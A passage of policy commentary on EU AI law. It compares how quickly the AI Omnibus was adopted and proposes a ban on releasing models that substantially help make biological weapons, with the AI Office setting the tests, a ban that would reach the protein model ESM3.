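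Legislation can be faster than guidance, though. The EU adopted the AI Omnibus less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, about half the time the Board took to finalise its blockchain draft. But a deadline was approaching, and companies wanted the high-risk rules postponed. A law that added duties for developers would probably meet more resistance.

Legislators could forbid the release of any model that gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, whatever kind of output it produces. The AI Office would then specify the tests for "substantial help" in an annex that it updates as models and tests improve. Such a law would cover the protein model ESM3 without anyone having to decide whether proteins are a language. But the AI Office would still need scientists who understand proteins, either to test the model or to check the developer's tests.
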